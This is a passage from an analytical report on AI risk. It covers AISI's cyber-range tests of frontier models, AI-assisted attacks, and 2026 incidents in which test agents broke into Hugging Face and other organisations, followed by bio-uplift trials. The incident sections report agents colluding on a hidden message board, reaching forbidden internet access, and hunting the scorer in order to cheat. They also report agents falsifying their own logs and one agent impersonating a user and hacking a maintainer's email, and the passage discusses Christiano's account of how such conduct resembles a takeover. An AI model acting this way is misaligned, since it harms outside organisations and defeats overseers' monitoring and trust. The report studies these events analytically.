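A speaker's motive does not show whether a warning is true. If a model can help someone break into a hospital's network, it can do so whether or not its maker profits from saying so. Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as a developer's account of how capable an unreleased model is. Readers need much less trust in the speaker when independent testers have confirmed the claim. They need hardly any for the DNA letter, because its signatories admitted that the evidence was mixed and asked for a measure that would make sense even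 if AI gave terrorists no help.

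## Measured hacking ability and attacks by people using AI

Much of the independent evidence on how well AI models can hack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. AISI tests models on individual tasks, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete, and runs them on cyber ranges. Models have improved so quickly that AISI keeps having to build harder tests.

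### Single tasks and time horizons

In a typical single task, a tester hides a "flag", usually a short piece of text, inside a vulnerable system. The model has to find a weakness and retrieve the flag. AISI grades these tasks by the human skill they require. At apprentice level, the success rate of AI models rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At expert level, no model could complete a task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate at that level for Anthropic's new model.

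OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, cites an AISI report of 30 April 2026 in which GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was slightly higher, so gaps of a few points between models probably mean little. GPT-5.5 also took under 11 minutes on a task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

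Testers can easily repeat single tasks and compare many models on them. But each task covers one skill, and a real attack may need dozens of steps across many machines. A model can also score highly by taking a shortcut the tester did not intend. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success rate is hard to interpret until someone has checked how the model succeeded.

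A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 80%. AISI estimates how long each task in its test would take a human expert, then calculates the time horizon from the model's scores. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the test.

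In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which multiplies it by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At the faster rate, a 16-minute horizon would take nearly two years to reach eight hours. But about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI does not know whether these results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

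By then AISI's collection of tasks was almost too easy to be useful. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI cannot use the collection to measure how the best models would do on a job lasting a week. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The horizons measured under the limit therefore understate what an attacker using more tokens could achieve.

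AISI also timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. The trend before Mythos Preview still seems fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. AISI also gets 4.2 months from the results of METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons on software engineering, a related but broader skill.

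A model with a time horizon of eight hours can't necessarily do everything an expert does in a working day. Models fail at some things that people do quickly, and AISI's tasks are self-contained.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI's first widely reported range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that an attacker can take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the range does not test breaking in from outside.

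In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office computing section, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

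AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could easily be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45% would get three or fewer successes in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and six or more in another quarter. The first successes on "Cooling Tower" are better evidence that the newer version was more capable.

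Nobody was defending either network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### A harder range

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much tougher range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped to build it and that the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and software on its machines automatically looks for attacks. The builders did not deliberately leave a route in. AISI gave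 the models no guidance beyond their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Luck is a poor explanation for results this uniform, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 3% of the time.

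GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

| AISI range | What the model faces | Results |
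|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, about 20 human hours; no active defenders | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Seven-step attack on an industrial control system; no active defenders | Mythos Preview failed, newer version 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network with automated protection and no planted route; no human defenders | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

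The range was easier than AISI had intended. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details, so the range again mostly tested what an attacker can do after getting in. One of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, the systems lacked recent security updates, and no security team was watching. Unlike most real companies, the fictional one used no cloud services.

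In other respects the result probably understates what the models can do, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model might have improved it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because the models had done original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before. The published results cover only OpenAI's models, but AISI said it would test other companies' models too.

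### How developers rate their own models

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for an ordinary launch and held it back from the public in April 2026, after the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software (Computer Weekly, *UK to build 'national cyber shield' to protect against AI cyber threats*). Dan Jarvis, the British security minister, said human experts and automated tools had missed some of these flaws for more than two decades. Anthropic also started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software.

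Many people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. AISI found the same on single tasks. That is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely capable, but both models could still be dangerous. The independent cyber-range results support a more modest version of Anthropic's warning, that its model could take over a weakly defended network without human help.

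OpenAI rates its models' cyber ability against its own capability thresholds. The ratings rose from "High" in February 2026 to "Critical" in September, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive the higher rating. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, explains that a "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws across hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance.

"Zero Energy" gives this rating some independent support, since GPT-6 Astra defeated a hardened network there with no guidance. The security company Irregular also tested the model on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

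AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so a customer would not get the same help. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a determined attacker can try more than once. OpenAI said in response to the December results that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report.

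### What attackers have done

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed one of the first detailed cases of a cyber attack using AI. It said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded with a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The AI also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

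A year later, several governments reported attacks in quick succession. The European Commission first detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October 2026 and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). On 25 November the Canadian foreign ministry discovered a breach of its export permit system. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says* reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents.

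Two days after the Canadian discovery, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced that some of its online services were down. The cause was a cyber attack, and Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. Benefit and pension payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that it had lost customer data.

None of the three governments had publicly named its attackers, and Canada did not link its breach to the other two. There is also less evidence that AI was involved than the headlines suggest. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the British government has not identified the AI tools, and warns readers not to treat the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding. Canada said only that the attackers appeared to be using AI-enabled tools. Investigators may have good reasons for these judgements,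 but they have published too little for anyone else to check them.

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, many of them using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model operate conventional hacking tools and use the results to adjust its next attempt. Security professionals developed several of these frameworks for legitimate testing. Criminals now combine them with open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

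According to the NCSC, the attackers mostly exploited old problems such as default passwords and badly configured systems, and the frameworks gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. But attacks did become faster, cheaper and more persistent. Richard Horne, the agency's head, expects an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (ITPro, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). This uplift from automation is real but fairly simple. In the formula from the first section, it mainly raises N, the number of attempts. It may also raise the chance of success, because defenders have less time to respond, but so far it does not seem to have given ordinary criminals the skills of an elite team.

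### How many more attacks

The most dramatic figures come from companies that sell security services. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* passes on a Reuters survey of 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, many of which saw increases of between 30% and 100% on the same period a year earlier. Individual companies' own counts for October vary widely:

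| Company | Its own count |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks three times as high as in October 2025 |
| GuidePoint Security | Emergency requests from regular clients up fivefold |
| Cisco | Incidents more than double its monthly average for 2026 |
| Kroll | 72% more than a year earlier |

These companies count different things, and a rise in one company's cases may partly reflect new customers or more worried existing ones. The companies also benefit when people fear attacks. Still, attacks probably rose that autumn, because so many firms reported an increase at once. Their counts do not show how much of the rise AI caused. Another vendor, Infrawatch, found 10,848 services running offensive frameworks on 8,105 machines, but these are tools rather than break-ins, and some users may be legitimate testers.

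Official figures for the year to August 2026 are much less alarming. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Computer Weekly had reported more than 200 nationally significant incidents for the year before. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, so the apparent fall is not very reassuring. But the figures give no sign that the gains in hacking ability measured by AISI had led to more serious attacks on Britain by the summer, though the period ended just before the autumn rise.

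The NCSC also thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

### The outages of November 2026

On the public evidence, technical problems caused a series of large computer failures in the same weeks as the government breaches, although many people suspected an AI attack. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists the official explanations. A software defect and overloaded equipment caused Microsoft's email and office services to fail around the world on 12 and 13 November. The replacement of a router led to the longest nationwide halt to American flights in 25 years, and a hardware bug at a JPMorgan Chase data centre delayed payments.

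The run of failures was still unusual. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* cites an analysis by Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, who found nothing as bad since August 2013. JPMorgan had recently suffered a cyber attack, which probably added to the confusion, but its payment failure was a separate event. Jay Clayton, the American director of national intelligence, said the outages were neither a cyber attack nor the coordinated work of a state.

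Some outside experts wanted a proper investigation. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times (*'It's not fine'*, 2026) that a common agent behind the failures seemed very unlikely, but he could not rule one out. Walker (*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, 2026) also thought the outages were probably unconnected.

AI may have contributed to these outages without any attack. Clayton blamed organisations' efforts to repair and upgrade old systems. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that AI now finds flaws in so many systems at once that companies have to repair them in a hurry, which strains the systems. That explanation is plausible for some of the failures, though nobody has shown that it accounts for the worst ones. Advocates of a pause have no evidence for counting these outages as AI attacks.

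### How far the tests carry over

The main doubt about AISI's results is that succeeding on a cyber range is easier than harming a real organisation. A range may have no active defenders, and an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it.

"Zero Energy" addresses part of this. Its designers hardened the network and did not plant a route through it, and the new models beat it every time. But the models did not have to hide from human defenders, and a median run of 15 hours would give an alert security team many chances to notice and intervene. Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the NCSC, said the tests do not show that a model could evade a capable team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

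Many organisations have no such team. Haigh also suggested the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The lack of defenders in the simulation is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI can break into a well-guarded bank, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it can break into a small hospital or a local council.

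The number of vulnerabilities an AI model finds shows very little about harm. Some flaws are useless to an attacker, others work only in combination, and the software's maker can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Mythos Preview reportedly helped to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, a widely used web browser, but WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) points out that nobody disclosed how severe they were. An earlier test with a Claude Opus model had found 22 in Firefox, of which 14 were highly severe.

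But models can now do more than find isolated flaws. When AISI tested frontier models on its own research platform, one found a weakness that took five steps to exploit and would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Finding it cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Irregular's challenges also required models to achieve a concrete aim on real products. Both tests were done with permission and caused no harm, but they make it hard to argue that models have this skill only in artificial networks.

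AISI also removed safeguards for its tests. A criminal with an ordinary account has to get past refusals and monitoring, gain access to a target, and then avoid detection. AISI did not measure how much more a person could do with these models than with older tools, so "Zero Energy" is strong evidence of ability but only indirect evidence of uplift.

The best evidence that AI helps attackers comes from the attacks themselves, in which attackers use tools already in circulation to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more often. A pause on training new models would do little about that. It could matter more for the abilities that AISI measured in December, which attackers are not known to have used. The NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable abilities to appear during 2027.

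## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In several of the break-ins that became public in 2026, AI agents working on tests went beyond their tasks and got into outside organisations' systems without anyone choosing the target or ordering an attack. The largest of these attacks hit the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI ran this model with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see its full ability.

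OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. From 8 July, agents stuck on their tasks set up a shared message board and got online. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

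Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. But of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

The agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. They then ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with login details for Hugging Face's internal messaging. When Hugging Face shut them out, they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research machines. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

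| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes an internal service; the repairs happen to wipe the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board during the hacking test |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
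| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects its agents' activity and links it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The victim therefore told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to find out. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, even though colleagues had seen signs of it in May. They restarted the tests, and agents had a new board within days. OpenAI (2026) first presented the affair as a security incident during model evaluation. It published its full findings on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published theirs.

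### What drove the agents

The investigators' evidence about motives comes from about 1,300 transcripts containing the reasoning that models wrote out as they worked. "Motive" here means the purpose an agent gave in that reasoning, which may not fully explain its behaviour.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. If every task had been equally likely to come up, the figure would have been about 22%. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw an agent had to use could not be exploited.

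Agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, with stealing answers less important. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that when METR's software classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it marked 97 as looking for the scorer's code or information about it.

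OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their first cheat and passed, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some press accounts get this wrong. *Експерт от OpenAI*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, says the agents secured themselves high marks.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. According to OpenAI, one wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others gave up their own chances of success to help the group, for instance by ending their runs early to gather information about the scorer. A few refused to take part and called the attack unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

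At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified some of it. The falsifications that the investigators found were small trials aimed at the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but a false record misleads a human investigator just as well as it misleads a scorer.

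OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They could not run the main model themselves, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the behaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own machines. The scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The finding that the agents were after a test score explains this attack, but it does not rule out worse behaviour by similar agents.

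### Incidents at other companies

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some of them as early as April. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use, and that malicious software published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

More cases emerged in the following months. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a web page from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists attacks by agents on a German wiki, a gym's booking website and an Australian government healthcare site. None did significant damage, but the Australian case shows that agents can reach a government service as well as less critical targets.

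METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face incident was therefore not an isolated case. But nobody knows how many agent runs the 44 incidents came from, so we can't tell how common such behaviour is. The count also includes faked results, which are much less serious than breaking into a company.

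AISI examined 122 test runs and found 19 unauthorized actions on live systems, spread over 10 of the runs (about 8%). With so few cases, the underlying share of runs with such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, and agents in ordinary use may behave differently from agents under test.

One AISI test became well known through Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots on human ratings. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his account, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project to complete a challenge. When the person who maintained the project stood in its way, the agent hid its actions, posed as an ordinary user under a second identity to argue that the code was acceptable, and broke into the maintainer's email. In this account the agent tried to deceive a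 person, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had mostly tried to fool software.

AISI also counted unrequested attacks in a fully simulated test, where they could not endanger anyone. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. As in its cyber-range tests, AISI had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking.

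The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could reflect greater hacking ability, a greater inclination to misbehave, or both, because AISI counted completed attacks, which require both. GPT-6 Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol, so ability could account for some or even most of the increase. The cause matters little to a potential victim but a lot to a developer, because training a model to stay within its task would not help much if its inclination to attack had hardly changed and the increase came from greater skill.

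### What the incidents change in the argument

The misuse argument for a pause rests partly on the claims that some people would try to do harm and that AI gives them real help. An attack by AI agents can happen even if both claims are false. OpenAI's staff did not want to harm Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company was using the model. Doubting that many people would attempt a catastrophic attack is a good objection to the misuse argument, but it doesn't apply to attacks like this one.

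Instead of those two claims, the argument needs evidence that agents will sometimes attack without being asked. That evidence now exists for small attacks. The number of attempts in the formula for expected harm now depends on how many agents companies run, rather than on how many criminals or terrorists there are. A single company can start tens of thousands of agents in a day.

The simple formula may be too optimistic, because agents' attempts can depend on one another. One agent started the message board at the centre of the attack, and one found the first way into Hugging Face. Hundreds of others could use each discovery within hours. Making each agent ten times less likely to misbehave might therefore not make a large attack ten times less likely, because one agent may be enough to start it.

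Models can also cause harm before they are released. The attacks on Hugging Face and on Anthropic's three victims began in the developers' own tests, so a deployment hold would not have prevented them. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model in any case. A hold would still protect against misuse by outsiders and against harm that agents might do when customers use them.

This is a problem for proposals that rely on testing. Testers turn safeguards down so that they can measure a model's dangerous abilities, and the tests become more dangerous as models become more capable. If laboratories stopped these tests, nobody would know when a model had crossed a capability threshold. The obvious remedy is to make the test environment at least as secure as the public product, which a developer can do without stopping training.

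Unauthorised messages and internet access began during training runs in May and June. If OpenAI had halted training before then, those runs would not have happened and the research model might not have existed. Once the model existed, a ban on new training would not have stopped the hacking test. A pause meant to prevent incidents like this would have to cover what companies do internally with finished models.

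These incidents support only the cyber attack part of the case for a pause. None of them involved biology, and an agent breaking into servers to improve a test score is little evidence of whether a person could make a pathogen with AI help.

### Bad test set-ups, or an early loss of control

Some people see the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of engineering and management. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, takes this view in its title. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. If this view is right, the remedy is better test environments, closer monitoring and faster responses, and the breach is a weak reason to slow AI development.

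There is good evidence for this reading. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and did not reward them for stopping. It did not monitor the models' reasoning during these tests, though it already did so for much of its other work. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by up to a factor of 100. The breaches by Anthropic's agents also began with mistakes in setting up tests.

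The agents did not act like determined enemies either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents also often got in one another's way.

But the most encouraging figures come from OpenAI, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check its safeguards. OpenAI also tuned its monitoring after the incident to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, so it may miss a different kind of attack. Running more agents would also offset a hundredfold reduction, and a hundred times as many runs would cancel it out.

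Paul Christiano gave the most prominent statement of the opposing view in his Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and OpenAI's safety and security committee, and advises the American government's AI testing centre, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

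According to the published introduction to the lectures, Christiano argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. Agents that people had meant to keep apart began working together, gained access to more and more systems, and eventually controlled the machines that ran their own tests. The attack differed from a takeover attempt mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

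Christiano thinks the underlying cause is how companies train models. Training rewards high scores, so it produces systems that pursue them and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He asked what would happen if the same kind of failure occurred with the AI systems of 2028. Better test environments would help today, but he thinks they treat a symptom that will get worse as models improve.

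OpenAI's findings partly support him. Prying into test systems and sending unauthorised messages both became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model, and OpenAI says training reinforced the prying. This is hard to explain by a bad test set-up alone, because poor containment explains how the agents got out but not why so many kept trying. OpenAI accepts much of this in its technical report, where it describes the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

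By Christiano's own account, the agent in the AISI test with the software maintainer did treat a human as an obstacle, so one of the two things missing at Hugging Face has appeared elsewhere on a small scale, but the other has not. Where investigators examined the agents' reasoning, it was about finishing a task or passing a test. Seeking permanent control over human institutions would be a very large step beyond that, and the incidents contain no direct evidence that agents would take it. Christiano would presumably answer that an agent could take that step without valuing power for its own sake, because people who might lower its score or switch it off could keep it from scoring well.

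His forecasts go much further than the evidence from the incidents. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could. He also said that no model or comparable past event could be used to calculate the odds, and that any figure was a subjective opinion. His account of the July attack rests on detailed records, and a reader can accept it without accepting his forecasts.

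In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano says laboratories should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because he fears a rival could otherwise steal a system that its makers had decided to slow down. He also thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later when it matters. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that when Christiano joined the foundation's board in September, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

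Both readings can be true of the July attack. OpenAI made avoidable mistakes, and it had also trained a model that responded to an impossible task by attacking strangers' computers. The readings differ on whether containment and monitoring can keep up as agents become more capable. If incidents fell after the summer's repairs, with more capable models and as many runs, that would support the engineering view, while new break-outs from environments that developers had just strengthened would support Christiano's. Companies cannot settle the question by counting the cases they choose to disclose, which is one reason METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

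One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI also used the term "warning shot" and paused some of its training. The next incident should be smaller if the problem was careless testing, but if the problem was the models themselves, a developer might get no comparable warning before a serious incident. This is because a more capable swarm could hide what it did better than these agents, which had only experimented with forging records.

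## What trials show about AI help with biological weapons

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. Transformer reported in February 2026 that nobody had carried out an AI-assisted biological attack. The evidence on biology therefore comes from experiments, all of which stop well short of making a weapon.

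### Knowledge is only one barrier

Making a biological weapon requires knowledge, practical skill, materials, equipment and a firm intention to use it. A chatbot mostly supplies knowledge, which may not be what most people lack. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, told Transformer that AI still makes a stark difference, because a person can now get all the information by asking one question instead of searching for the pieces and probably failing.

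Asking people to build a biological weapon with and without AI would settle how much AI helps, but it would be unethical. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes and have to judge how far the results carry over to real weapons. They have few past attacks to check that judgement against, because people with a motive for such an attack have rarely had the expertise and resources.

Even a perfect trial would answer only part of the question, because it would reveal nothing about how many people would try.

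### Question tests

The most widely quoted evidence, which is also the weakest, comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. About three dozen experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest AI models scored between 55% and 61%, according to *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, May 2026). OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, beat 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

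Another SecureBio test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because someone might use them as weapons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI model called Beam scored 61% on the test, compared with 31% for human experts.

These scores show that models know a lot about practical virology. But the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the Beam report treats the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The questions were also written by experts, who know which details matter. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not be able to describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer.

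The tests were more informative when models did badly on them. A developer could then cite a score below the experts' as a reason to think the danger was low. METR says developers can no longer make that argument because models now outperform experts on most biology tests. But a high score doesn't prove that the danger is high.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, measured uplift directly by comparing beginners who answered questions with AI models to beginners who had only the internet. The group with AI was 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, the beginners with AI scored 28%, which was above the experts' average but well below what models could score alone, so the beginners missed many correct answers that the models could give.

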